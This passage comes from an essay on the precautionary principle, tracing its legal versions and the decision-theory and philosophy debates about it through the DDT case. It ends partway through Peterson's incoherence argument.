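The best-known version dates from the same year and is much weaker. Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to put off cost-effective measures. They are to follow this approach "according to their capabilities", so a poor country can do less than a rich one. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, point out that somebody can comply with this rule without taking any precautions, as long as uncertainty is not the excuse.

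### Wingspread and the European Commission

In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, philosophers and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, to agree on a stronger rule. They included Konrad von Moltke, who had explained the German principle to British readers ten years earlier. Their statement, in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), covers any activity that "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", however small or reversible. It says that people should then take precautionary measures even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and that the proponent of the activity should bear the burden of proof. The participants objected that existing policies gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims to prove the damage. Mamie Ella Plyler and Dottie Colson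 had faced that burden in Georgia half a century before.

The Wingspread statement had no legal force, but the precautionary principle already had legal force in Europe. The European Community's treaty had based environmental policy on it since the early 1990s, though without defining it. In 1998 the Court of Justice upheld a ban on British beef exports, imposed because of mad cow disease, and held that the authorities did not have to wait until a risk to health became fully apparent.

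The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) set out how officials should apply the principle. They must first identify a possible harm and have scientists evaluate the evidence. If there are reasonable grounds for concern but the size of the risk remains uncertain, politicians decide whether to act. Any measure should be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, treat similar cases alike, take account of the costs and benefits of both action and inaction, and be revised as new evidence arrives. It can be as mild as a research programme or a public warning.

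The Commission reasoned that if harm will appear only 10 or 20 years after exposure, the only time to reduce it is during the exposure. Officials should therefore count long-term effects when they judge whether a measure is proportionate. This reasoning fits DDT particularly well because DDT accumulates, so a regulator who compares crop losses and bird deaths in a single year will underestimate its harm.

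European law already treated pesticides, drugs and food additives as hazardous until their makers showed otherwise, whereas the American law of 1947 had treated pesticides as safe until shown to be hazardous. For products that needed no approval before sale, the Commission allowed officials to place the burden of proof on the maker case by case, but not as a general rule.

The Commission also wanted to reassure trading partners who suspected precaution was an excuse to keep out their goods. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules on food safety and on animal and plant health let a country restrict a product provisionally when the evidence is insufficient, but the country must then seek better evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time. The Commission went too far when it called precaution a full-fledged and general principle of international law. Two years earlier, the WTO's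 appeal judges had declined to decide whether it was one.

### What separates a weak version from a strong one

Turner and Hartzell compare versions of the precautionary principle using a scheme that the philosopher Neil Manson published in 2002. Every precautionary rule has a damage condition (what kind of harm it covers), a knowledge condition (how much evidence must link the activity to the harm) and a remedy (what people should do). Weak versions only rule out uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing, while strong versions require action or make the activity's proponent prove that it is acceptable.

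| Version | Threat | Evidence needed | Response | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly, 1982 | Significant risk to nature | Effects not fully understood | Do not proceed; the proponent must show that benefits outweigh damage | Strong |
| North Sea Conference, 1987 | Harm to marine life from persistent, toxic, bioaccumulating substances | Reason to assume that harm is likely | Cut emissions at source | Strong but narrow |
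| United Nations, Rio, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage | Less than full certainty | Do not use uncertainty to delay cost-effective measures | Weak |
| Science and Environmental Health Network, 1998 | Any harm to health or the environment | Cause and effect not fully established | Take precautions; the proponent bears the burden of proof | Strong |
| European Commission, 2000 | Harm beyond what society has chosen to accept | Reasonable grounds for concern after a scientific evaluation | Decide whether to act; keep any measure proportionate and under review | Intermediate |

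The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* likewise treats the Rio version as weaker than Wingspread's. The Wingspread version is easy to trigger, but it doesn't specify what precaution to take. Turner and Hartzell note that "precaution" could mean giving up the activity, making harm less likely, limiting the damage or arranging to repair it afterwards. Someone could have cited the Wingspread statement to support either a ban on DDT or a better warning label.

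### Three versions applied to DDT

If officials had judged DDT using only what people knew at the time, the Rio, Commission and World Charter versions of the precautionary principle would have led them to very different decisions in 1946, when people knew least.

By then biologists knew that DDT killed fish but knew little about its long-term effects. Under the Rio version, officials would first have had to decide whether dead fish counted as serious or irreversible damage, since fish can return to a pond. If so, they could not have used the gaps in the evidence to delay a cheap restriction, such as keeping spray planes away from water. But the Rio version would have required almost nothing of them, because they could still have refused the restriction on the ground that the benefits of spraying were too large.

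Applied to DDT, the Commission's version of the precautionary principle would have required a scientific evaluation, an open decision and a later review. DDT's benefits were so large that officials would probably have settled for something like Cottam and Higgins's dose limits and more research. Those limits would have saved many fish but not the falcons, because people design precautions against dangers they already know about. Requiring approval before sale might not have helped either, since nobody would have asked the manufacturer to test DDT's effect on eggshells.

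The World Charter would have kept DDT off farms, because scientists had said they did not fully understand its effects. This would have prevented eggshell thinning, even though nobody had foreseen it. Soldiers could still have dusted clothes with DDT against typhus, since that posed little risk to nature.

However, the same rule would have blocked any other new insecticide whose long-term effects were unknown, including a harmless one. Growers would have kept using lead arsenate, unless officials applied the rule to old poisons too. The Charter also does not specify how much understanding is enough. If the Patuxent biologists had been more confident in their short tests, officials might have declared DDT well understood and released it. Philosophers still dispute whether such a strict rule can guide decisions at all.

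By 1960 the case for action was much stronger. Officials would have known about the robins and the Clear Lake grebes, though nobody had yet connected Ratcliffe's broken peregrine eggs with DDT. The damage would have been serious enough to trigger the Rio version, so officials could no longer have answered complaints about elm spraying by asking for complete proof. They could still have chosen how to respond, and could have argued that saving the elms was worth losing some robins.

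The Commission's version would have justified ending the treatment of lakes and elms, cutting other uses where substitutes existed, and paying for research on predators. That is close to what President Kennedy's scientists recommended in 1963. The Commission's version would not clearly have required an end to spraying cotton, because nobody had yet shown that residues from ordinary farming were harming distant birds. The World Charter would still have forbidden farm use, as it would have in 1946, but officials could now have defended the decision with evidence of actual damage.

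In 1968 officials would have had the British and American eggshell measurements, but not yet the feeding experiments with kestrels. Both the Commission's version of the principle and the World Charter's would have supported ending most farm use of DDT. The Commission's version could have produced something like the 1972 order four years earlier, with exceptions for disease control and for crops without substitutes.

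Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration would have undermined Sweeney's argument that nobody had shown harm to birds from the specific uses under review. But an official could still have complied with it and kept DDT on cotton by relying only on Sweeney's other finding, that the benefits outweighed the harm.

### The Stockholm Convention's screen

In May 2001 governments adopted the Stockholm Convention, a treaty written for pollutants that behave like DDT. It initially covered 12 substances or groups of substances, including dieldrin, toxaphene, PCBs and DDT, but allowed the use of DDT for disease control. Any member country can propose another chemical, and an annex to the treaty, *Information Requirements and Screening Criteria*, sets out the evidence it must supply. The table below adds a last column showing how DDT compares.

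| Property | Numerical threshold | Other evidence accepted | DDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Half-life over 2 months in water, or over 6 months in soil or sediment | Signs that it is otherwise persistent enough | Half-life of 2 to 15 years in soil |
| Bioaccumulation | Over 5,000 times the concentration in water, in aquatic species; failing such data, a log Kow over 5 | High build-up in other species, high toxicity, or measurements in wildlife | Log Kow of about 6.9 |
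| Long-range transport | Half-life in air over 2 days, if it travels significantly by air | Worrying levels far from the source, or other monitoring data | Found in Antarctic penguins and seals |
| Adverse effects | None | Evidence of harm, or toxicity data that indicate possible damage | Kills fish and thins eggshells |

Log Kow measures how much more readily a chemical dissolves in octanol, a stand-in for body fat, than in water. A value of 5 means that the concentration in octanol is 100,000 times that in water, and DDT's ratio is about 80 times higher than that. The country must also cover any relevant breakdown products, such as DDE for DDT.

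The threshold for soil roughly separates chemicals that accumulate under yearly spraying from those that hardly do. If the half-life is six months, a quarter of each dose remains after a year, and after many years the soil holds about 1.33 doses just after each spraying (1/(1 − 0.25)). If the half-life is ten years, 93 per cent remains after a year and the soil eventually holds about 15 doses.

The numbers depend on where people take the measurements. In some tropical countries half the DDT disappeared from soil in less than six months, so a test done only there could have put it below the threshold. The annex allows for this by accepting other evidence of persistence, but that makes the screen harder to apply mechanically. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Pesticide Registration Toolkit* treats the criteria for transport and adverse effects as partly subjective. Its tool for identifying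 highly hazardous pesticides includes only the criteria for persistence and bioaccumulation, and regulators have to judge the other criteria themselves.

After a chemical passes the screen, a committee of 31 experts assesses the risk and the options for control, and governments then decide whether to ban or restrict it. The committee may not stop a proposal merely because full scientific certainty is lacking, which makes the Rio wording a rule of procedure. The treaty also requires countries that assess new pesticides to use these criteria to keep similar chemicals off the market, so a new pesticide like DDT would be screened before it was first sold.

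The four criteria improve on the tests of 1945 because nobody has to guess which animal will suffer or how. DDT would have met all four by the mid-1960s at the latest, when researchers found it in Antarctic animals, so the screen would have identified it before researchers weighed old eggshells and discovered that shells had become thinner. Chemists could have gathered some of the evidence in 1946 by measuring how long DDT lasted in soil and how it divided between oil and water, without knowing what it would do to falcons.

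The screen works only for harms that resemble DDT's, because a chemical must meet every criterion. Methyl parathion is dangerous to farm workers, but it is unlikely to qualify because it breaks down too quickly. Asbestos and the chlorofluorocarbons that damage the ozone layer, two of the hazards covered in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), do not build up along food chains.

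Testing in fish can also mislead. A fish may lose a moderately fat-soluble chemical through its gills, but a seal or a person cannot breathe it out, so the chemical can build up in mammals even though it looks harmless in fish. The annex accepts evidence from other species, but someone must first think to collect it.

Even a chemical that breaks down quickly can be present all the time if people keep releasing it. If its half-life in a lake is 30 days and a factory discharges the same amount every day, the lake will eventually hold about 43 days' worth of discharge (30/ln 2, ignoring losses through the outlet). The fish would be exposed all year to a substance whose half-life is well below the threshold for persistence.

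The screen can also produce false positives. A chemical might last for years in mud, travel far in air and build up in fish near a factory, yet never reach harmful levels in remote places because little of it settles there. To guard against this, the annex calls for comparing, where possible, the levels that cause harm with those measured or expected far from the source.

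## Since 1974: the decision theory of waiting for evidence

The precautionary rules that governments adopted from 1982 on let them act without full proof, but mostly left open how strong the evidence had to be. Decision theory gives a simple answer if officials can put rough figures on the two mistakes they might make. Suppose that restricting a safe chemical (a false positive) costs F, and leaving a harmful one in use (a false negative) costs N. If the probability of harm is p, restriction has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and continued use an expected cost of pN. Restriction is therefore the better choice when

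p > F/(F + N).

If the loss from restricting a harmless chemical (F) is 1 and the loss from failing to restrict a harmful one (N) is 9, officials should restrict the chemical once the probability of harm exceeds 10 per cent. The ordinary civil standard of proof, more likely than not, is right only if the two mistakes are equally bad. Ruckelshaus's argument about substitutes is a special case in which the substitute is as good as DDT, so F and the threshold are both zero.

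In 1978 the economist Talbot Page argued for balancing the two costs in this way. According to a summary published by the National Academies, he found this clearly better than trying to avoid only one kind of mistake. An official who tried only to avoid false negatives would have to ban everything. But the formula does not supply F and N, and a cotton grower and an ornithologist would value the loss of a falcon very differently.

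### Who decides how much proof is enough

Scientists face a similar choice when they accept or reject a hypothesis, because evidence never makes it certain. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Rudner (1953) argued that they must therefore judge how bad a mistake would be. We would need very strong evidence to conclude that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison, but much less to conclude that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wanted scientists to make these judgements openly, since they would otherwise make them haphazardly.

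In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) replied that scientists should neither accept nor reject hypotheses. A laboratory that tests a batch of polio vaccine may not know whether a doctor will give it to children or a vet will give it to pet monkeys, and no single standard of proof suits both uses. Jeffrey proposed that scientists report the probability and leave the decision to the user. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the batch contains live virus, a vet who accepts a risk of up to 10 per cent can use it, but a doctor who accepts no more than 0.1 per cent should not.

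Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 1 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 1 per cent, so the same problem arises. Jeffrey conceded that this was a serious difficulty. He also conceded that his view did not resemble ordinary science, since physics textbooks print Maxwell's equations without probabilities. Still, Jeffrey's advice would have improved the report on the Patuxent shrews, which described the drop as doubtful without an estimate of how large a loss the counts could have missed.

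Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, raised the stronger objection that scientists make many risky choices before they have any probability to report. Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong in accepting a hypothesis, and Douglas extended the idea to choosing methods and interpreting data. Her main example is a 1978 study in which Dow Chemical toxicologists gave rats dioxin, a highly toxic chlorine compound, for two years. Pathologists later re-examined the same liver slides twice and counted different numbers of tumours each time. At the last count, which the paper industry requested, seven pathologists settled their disagreements by majority vote, and Maine then relaxed its dioxin rules.

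Counting every doubtful growth as a cancer could lead to needless regulation, while counting none could endanger people's health. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have solved this problem, because livers from the two higher-dose groups showed other damage that would have revealed the higher doses. Any probability of harm calculated from the tumour counts depends on the pathologists' judgements about doubtful growths.

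The study could also have missed a small risk because it had only 50 female rats at each dose. If a dose gave cancer to one extra rat in 100, there would be a 61 per cent chance (0.99⁵⁰) of no extra cases among 50 rats. The same increase in people would mean 10,000 extra cancers per million. A two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million, so researchers could not easily use thousands. They found no significant increase in cancer at the lowest dose and disagreed about whether any dose was safe. Countries that assumed there was a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as those that did not.

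How reassuring a negative result is depends on how likely the test is to detect a harmful chemical. Suppose that 20 of every 100 new chemicals are harmful, and that a test wrongly flags 5 per cent of the safe ones. If it detects 80 per cent of the harmful ones, 80 chemicals pass, 4 of them harmful, so the probability of harm after a pass is 5 per cent. If it detects only 20 per cent, 92 chemicals pass, 16 of them harmful, and the probability is 17 per cent. If the threshold for restriction is a 10 per cent probability of harm, officials should release a chemical that passes the better test and restrict one that passes the worse test, although both reports would read "no significant effect".

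In Douglas's view, the consequences of a mistake affect only how much evidence to require, and do not entitle scientists to believe whatever they would like to be true. The dispute continues. In 2019 Brian MacGillivray defended value-free risk assessment, and Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, answered that scientists still face trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that scientists who advise governments cannot avoid value judgements.

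For DDT, Douglas's objection matters more than Jeffrey's advice. The Patuxent biologists reported their results carefully, but they had sprayed only nests that already held eggs or young, and calculating a probability afterwards could not have made up for that choice.

### The value of waiting

The threshold formula takes the evidence as fixed, but officials can often wait for more. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher worked out what waiting is worth when a decision cannot be undone. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. If an owner builds on wild land, nobody can restore it, but an owner who waits can still build later. Waiting is worth more if the owner will learn something in the meantime. Arrow and Fisher called this extra value quasi-option value.

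Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated it as the difference between choosing after the facts are known and choosing beforehand on the basis of averages. For a chemical that officials could release later, it is

E[max(use, don't use)] − max(E[use], E[don't use]),

where E stands for the average over the possible outcomes. The difference is never negative, because someone who learns the facts can always ignore them. Fisher admitted that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had used only the averages.

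Suppose a new insecticide would bring benefits of 10 in each of two decades but has a 20 per cent chance of being harmful. If it is harmful, each decade of use does lasting damage of 80.

If farmers start now, the first period is worth 10 − 0.2 × 80 = −6 on average. If any harm shows by the end of that period, they continue only with a safe chemical, which adds 0.8 × 10 = 8, for a total of +2. If harm stays hidden, they use the chemical in both periods whether it is safe or not, for a total of −12. If they wait one period for a perfect test, they lose the first period's benefit but can use the chemical in the second if it passes, which is worth +8 on average.

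The table repeats the calculation for larger benefits.

| Policy | Benefit of 10 per period | Benefit of 20 | Benefit of 40 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Use now; harm shows after one period | +2 | +20 | +56 |
| Use now; harm stays hidden | −12 | +8 | +48 |
| Wait for a perfect test | +8 | +16 | +32 |
| Never use | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a benefit of 10, waiting is best whether or not harm would show quickly. With a benefit of 20, farmers should start at once if harm would show after one period, but wait if it would stay hidden. An analyst who ignored the option of waiting would compare +8 with 0, release the chemical and miss the better choice.

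When the benefit is 40, as in an epidemic, it is best to use the chemical now, even if harm stays hidden. The right decision can therefore depend on what the chemical is used for. An army doctor could be right to dust refugees' clothes with DDT against typhus, even though a cotton grower should have waited.

Quasi-option value is 8 in both the first and last columns, but waiting is the wrong choice in the last because it gives up a first period worth 24. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) corrected a critic who had confused the value of the information with the net benefit of waiting. They pointed out that Arrow and Fisher had never claimed that irreversible actions are always wrong.

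"Use it and watch" is a safe policy only if somebody is very likely to notice the harm in time. With a benefit of 10, it is better than never using the chemical only if the chance of noticing the harm after one period is above 86 per cent. For DDT and the peregrine, detection alone took about 11 years. If somebody notices the harm but farmers keep spraying through the second period during a legal dispute, the result is the same as if nobody had noticed.

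The figures for hidden harm also apply only if nobody runs the test once the chemical is on sale. If scientists ran the same test while farmers were spraying, and officials acted on the result at once, using the chemical now would be worth as much as if the harm had become visible without a test. Testing before release often has a practical advantage, because a company that can't sell its product until the tests are done has a strong reason to finish them.

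### Tests that miss some harms

No real test catches everything. Suppose a test catches a share d of harmful chemicals and never flags a safe one. A harmful chemical that passes does a net 70 of damage in the second period, its damage of 80 less the benefit of 10. Waiting for the test and releasing the chemical if it passes is therefore worth

8 − 0.2 × 70 × (1 − d) = 8 − 14(1 − d).

This beats using the chemical now and seeing any harm after one period, which is worth +2, only if d exceeds about 57 per cent. If harm from use would stay hidden, the best alternative is never to use the chemical, and d need only exceed 43 per cent. Below that level, officials should keep the chemical off the market even if it passes. The evidence threshold gives the same answer. With F at 10 and N at 70, it is 12.5 per cent, which is the probability of harm after a pass when d is 43 per cent.

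Testing more animals raises d only for harms that the test measures. If half of all harmful chemicals harm only eggs or young, a test that counts deaths, as the 1945 tests did, cannot raise d above 50 per cent.

Delay therefore helps only if somebody uses the time to look for the right harm. Five more years of the 1945 tests would have postponed DDT's benefits and probably ended in its release anyway. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, makes the same general point that there is nothing to gain from waiting if it cannot reduce ignorance.

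Sometimes people can learn only by going ahead with a project. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company has to drill some wells to find out how much there is. They thought environmental damage was usually different, because scientists could study it separately from the project. That was largely true of DDT. Biologists confirmed its effect on eggshells in captive birds, although broken eggs in the wild had led them to look.

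A small trial can be a good compromise. If spraying a tenth of the land revealed as much as spraying all of it, the loss in the first period would be 0.6 instead of 6. With a benefit of 10 per period, the whole plan would be worth 7.4, nearly as much as waiting for a perfect test. A DDT trial would have needed an area with several pairs of falcons and someone to measure their eggshells over several years, and the DDT would still have spread beyond that area.

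### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, of Aston University's Technology Policy Unit, described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but do not know enough to see why they should. By the time they can see the harm, the technology is so well established that changing it is slow and expensive.

DDT fits the first half of this dilemma well. In 1945 the government could have kept it off farms by not releasing it, but nobody knew about the danger to eggshells. The second half, that control becomes harder with time, fits less well. Manufacturers fought the ban for years, but by 1972 insect resistance and substitutes had probably made DDT cheaper to give up than it would have been in 1955.

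Collingridge therefore favored decisions that are easy to correct. He advised introducing technologies in small steps, keeping them flexible, and making sure that mistakes come to light quickly and do little harm. This differs from holding back a technology until somebody proves it safe.

The worked example shows why correctability is valuable. Suppose a rival insecticide brings the same benefit of 10 and is just as likely to be harmful, but breaks down within weeks, so if it is harmful, each period of use causes damage of 40 instead of 80. Using it now and watching for harm is worth 10 − 8 + 8 = +10, compared with +8 for waiting. Farmers could reasonably start using it at once, even though nobody knows more about its dangers than about the first chemical's. An official in 1945 could have preferred a less persistent insecticide for this reason without having heard of eggshell thinning.

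But whether a mistake can be corrected depends on the harm as well as the chemical. Methyl parathion breaks down quickly, but it can kill farm workers, and those deaths cannot be reversed. Introducing DDT in small steps would also have helped less than one might expect, because the first small residues of DDE cause much of the eggshell thinning. Many falcons could have been harmed while the amounts still seemed trivial.

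### What officials may not know

These answers depend on p and d, and officials acting in ignorance know neither. They can find out how often a test detects deaths, but not what share of all harms it covers, because the total includes harms nobody has thought of.

Rough estimates of p are sometimes enough. With a benefit of 10 per period and damage of 80, using the chemical now beats waiting for a perfect test only if p is below 12.5 per cent, or below 6.7 per cent if harm would stay hidden. An official who thinks p is somewhere between 20 and 50 per cent does not need a more precise estimate to choose between them. But a sensible entomologist in 1945 might have put the chance of serious harm to distant birds at 1 per cent, or never have considered it, and so would have released DDT. Some philosophers prefer rules that need no probabilities, such as maximin, which ranks each option by its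 worst outcome.

### Does more learning later call for more caution now?

People who expect to know more tomorrow do not always have a reason to be more careful today, as the example with a benefit of 20 shows. Suppose government scientists will finish a study at the end of the first period whether or not farmers are spraying by then, and officials will act on it immediately. Without the study, using the chemical in both periods is worth +8, and starting one period late is worth +4. With the study, these figures rise to +20 and +16. The study adds 12 to both, so it gives no reason to wait.

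Arrow and Fisher's developer is in a different position, because building rules out acting on later knowledge. Insecticides are partly like this, since farmers can stop spraying but can't remove the residues they have already left.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied a more general case, in which a loss hurts more when people are poorer. In their model, society uses a product in two periods, and between them scientists learn something about how harmful it is. The damage comes in the second period and depends on the total amount used, minus any of the earlier amount that has become harmless. Gollier and colleagues asked whether society should use less in the first period because it expects better information.

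They found two opposing effects. Better information lets society choose more efficiently later, so it can expect to be better off and has less reason to hold back now. This is the wealth effect. But later use will also respond more strongly to good or bad news, which makes the future more variable and gives people a reason to be careful beforehand. Gollier and colleagues call this the precautionary effect. For it to be the stronger of the two, P must be greater than 2A, where

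A = −v″/v′ and P = −v‴/v″.

Here v is the value people place on consumption, and the primes mark its successive derivatives. A measures their aversion to risk, and P measures their prudence, which is how strongly they save against future risks.

In a common version of the model, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1/c^γ, where c is consumption. Then A is γ/c and P is (γ + 1)/c, so the condition is met only when γ is less than 1. If doubling people's consumption exactly halves the value they place on an extra dollar, γ is 1 and the prospect of learning makes no difference. If the value falls by more than half, the prospect of learning is a reason to use more of the product now. Gollier and colleagues cite estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

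Irreversibility strengthens the case for caution. In one simulation with γ at 0.5, better information cut early use from 10 to 4, and early use fell below 2 when society could not remove the product faster than it decayed. With γ at 2, better information increased early use if society could remove the product. If society could not, early use fell slightly at some levels of information and rose at others.

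Economists still disagree about how often the prospect of learning more justifies caution. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the effect Arrow and Fisher described holds more widely than economists had recognized, though it can fail when people strongly prefer steady consumption over time. In *Option Value and Precaution*, Gollier and Treich think that the general advice to be more careful while waiting to learn more has a weak economic basis.

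Few researchers have measured how much quasi-option value matters in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as what the forests were worth to other countries.

The evidence threshold still holds because it does not depend on future learning. With a benefit of 10 per period, the first period of use is worth −6 on average whatever scientists discover later, which is enough reason not to start.

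## Since 1999: the dispute over whether a precautionary principle can guide choice

Officials can work out when to restrict a chemical if they can estimate the probability of harm and how serious each kind of mistake would be. People appeal to a precautionary principle when they lack those estimates. In 1999 *Nature* published "Precautionary principle stifles discovery", by the bioethicists Søren Holm and John Harris, and lawyers and philosophers have argued since then over whether such a principle can guide decisions.

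Critics mostly accept weak versions of the principle, such as the Rio Declaration's, and dispute the strong ones. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the weak versions truisms, though useful ones, because some people do demand certainty. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until "we are sure" that it is a problem.

### Why strong precaution may forbid every option

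In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) considers a rule that requires regulation whenever a risk to health, safety or the environment is scientifically plausible, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He objects that this rule forbids every option, including doing nothing, because regulation also creates risks.

Some of these risks come from losing a benefit. A regulator who demands long drug trials protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good ones from people who need them. Other risks come from substitutes. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. The head of the EPA said in 2001 that the cost of removing arsenic had forced some American water companies to close, and that their customers had then dug wells with even more arsenic. If the rule applies to all these risks, it "bans what it simultaneously mandates", as Sunstein put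 it in *Precautions & nature* (2008).

Critics of the precautionary principle often use DDT and malaria as their example, although Sunstein's article mentions it only in a footnote. In *How Precaution Kills*, Bate blames unwarranted fear of DDT for the return of malaria. That history is doubtful, since Sri Lanka's epidemic began before the bans, but DDT does show a logical problem with the strong version of the principle. In KwaZulu-Natal in 2000, the strong version forbade both bringing DDT back into houses, which exposed families to a possible carcinogen, and keeping it out, which exposed them to malaria.

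Some critics of the DDT bans want to keep the precautionary principle but apply it to the risks of banning DDT as well as the risks of using it. The policy analyst Indur Goklany argues that an informed use of the principle would let poor countries spray DDT against malaria, according to an Independent Institute review of one of his books.

Sunstein argues that the precautionary principle appeals to people because they overlook some risks. They mind losses more than missed gains, trust nature too much, judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind, ignore how likely it is, and forget the side effects of regulation. For example, an American in 1960 could picture a dead robin on the lawn more easily than a child with malaria on another continent. Sunstein therefore wants regulators to consider all the effects of a decision.

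This is good advice, but the same habits can also favour a new chemical. In 1945 anyone could see that DDT killed lice and potato beetles, while few people ever looked into a falcon's nest. Even a regulator who tried to consider every effect could not have included thin eggshells.

### Steel's reply, tested on farms and houses

The philosopher of science Daniel Steel replies to Sunstein's charge in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014). He first rejects several easier answers. One is to ignore any risk for which the evidence falls below a fixed level. This fails whenever the evidence for the precaution's own risks also exceeds that level. Another is that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, which might excuse a ban on DDT that let malaria spread. Citing the philosopher Christian Munthe, Steel answers that imposing a regulation is itself an action, so a government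 is responsible for the harm its ban does.

Steel's answer is proportionality, which he divides into two requirements, consistency and efficiency. Anyone who applies the principle must first specify the harm, the evidence and the remedy. Consistency means that this version of the principle must not also recommend against the remedy. Efficiency means choosing the cheapest remedy that meets this test. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steel would have officials set a safety target, count any failure to meet it as the harm, and demand only as much evidence as they need to keep the rule from contradicting itself.

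Climate change is one of Steel's examples. It could severely harm many millions of people, whereas an effective carbon tax would lower world output in 2050 by an estimated 1 to 3.5 per cent. Steel does not count that loss as a catastrophe, so a rule against catastrophes can recommend the tax without forbidding it.

A precautionary rule might require ending any practice if there is good evidence that it does serious and widespread harm to people or wildlife. By 1972 the use of DDT on cotton met this condition. The growers' extra costs would not count as harm, but poisonings from methyl parathion, a substitute for DDT, would. An immediate ban might therefore have failed the consistency test, whereas EPA's ban, with its six-month delay, had a better chance of passing. Efficiency would rule out anything much costlier, such as banning all insecticides on cotton.

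The same rule leads to a different conclusion for houses in a malarial area. If no other affordable insecticide kills the local mosquitoes, ending DDT spraying could cause many deaths, so under the rule DDT should not be banned. The rule allows a switch to bendiocarb where it works and the government can afford it. A milder precaution is to keep spraying but tell residents about possible side effects, as doctors do with prescription drugs. Bouwman and colleagues proposed this, according to Africa Fighting Malaria, a campaign group that denies that anyone has shown DDT to harm health. Warnings cost little and would increase malaria only if many residents then refused the spray.

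Steel's method thus avoids paralysis and distinguishes the use of DDT on farms from its use in houses, as the American order of 1972 did. It gives a less clear answer for 1946. If a plausible threat were enough evidence, the rule would apply to DDT on farms. But without DDT, growers would have kept using lead arsenate, which was also plausibly dangerous. A complete ban might therefore have failed the consistency test, leaving dose limits and small trials as the options.

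The result also depends on how officials define the harm. If they count only damage to wildlife, they leave out the deaths from methyl parathion, and the principle allows an immediate ban. Reviewing Steel's book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, the philosopher Neil Manson makes a related complaint. Steel gives clear examples of what is and is not a catastrophe, Manson writes, but does not say how to judge the cases in between or how to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one.

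### Catastrophes that are merely possible

In 2002, Manson raised a different objection, against the rule that people should take precautions whenever an activity might cause a catastrophe. He compared this rule to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal punishment. As Turner and Hartzell explain, the standard reply to the wager is that some other god might punish people for believing out of caution. In the same way, a precaution might also cause a catastrophe.

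In 1945 somebody could have imagined that DDT would ruin the soil and cause a famine, or that insects would cause one if farmers did not get DDT. If we know only that both are possible, we have no reason to think one more likely than the other. Treating the famine as infinitely bad does not help us choose, because any chance of an infinite loss, however small, gives an infinite expected loss, so using DDT and withholding it would look equally bad.

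The usual answer is to require more than the possibility of harm. Steel's preferred rule is to restrict an activity if a "scientifically plausible mechanism" connects it to a catastrophe. David Resnik, another philosopher, requires a threat to be plausible and serious, and judges plausibility by criteria such as precedent, analogy and fit with accepted science.

This requirement breaks the tie in the example. American farmers had fed the country through the war without DDT, so nobody had much reason to expect a famine if they waited a few more years for it. But scientists knew by 1946 that DDT was long-lasting, stayed in fat and killed fish, which made harm to fish-eating animals plausible.

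But Turner and Hartzell point out that a demand for evidence can be too strict as well as too lax. A principle for uncertain cases is useless if it applies only after the uncertainty is gone. If "mechanism" means a full biochemical explanation, the evidence on DDT didn't meet the requirement even in 1972, because biologists were still arguing over how DDE affects the shell gland. If a plausible route from the spray to the animal is enough, the evidence met it in 1946, though nobody could have said then what the poison would do to the animal. The looser meaning is more useful and is enough to answer Manson's objection.

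### Peterson's proof

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson argued in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* that even a modest precautionary rule contradicts other reasonable conditions on choice. In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, Boyer-Kassem (2017) sets out the four conditions used in the more powerful of Peterson's two proofs. In these conditions, "fatal" describes any outcome worse than some cut-off, whether or not anyone dies.

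| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Precaution | If one act is more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, prefer the other, provided the fatal outcomes are equally bad, the chances are not negligible and the gap between them is large enough |
| Trade-off (Peterson's "Archimedes") | If a good outcome becomes likelier at the expense of an even better one, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it |
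| Dominance | If one act turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, do not prefer the other |
| Total order | Rank all acts against one another without going in circles |

Two imaginary sprays show where the conflict lies.

| Outcome | Value | Spray A | Spray B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Good harvest | +10 | 40% | 58% |
| Poor harvest | 0 | 59% | 39% |
| Workers poisoned | −90 | 1% | 3% |

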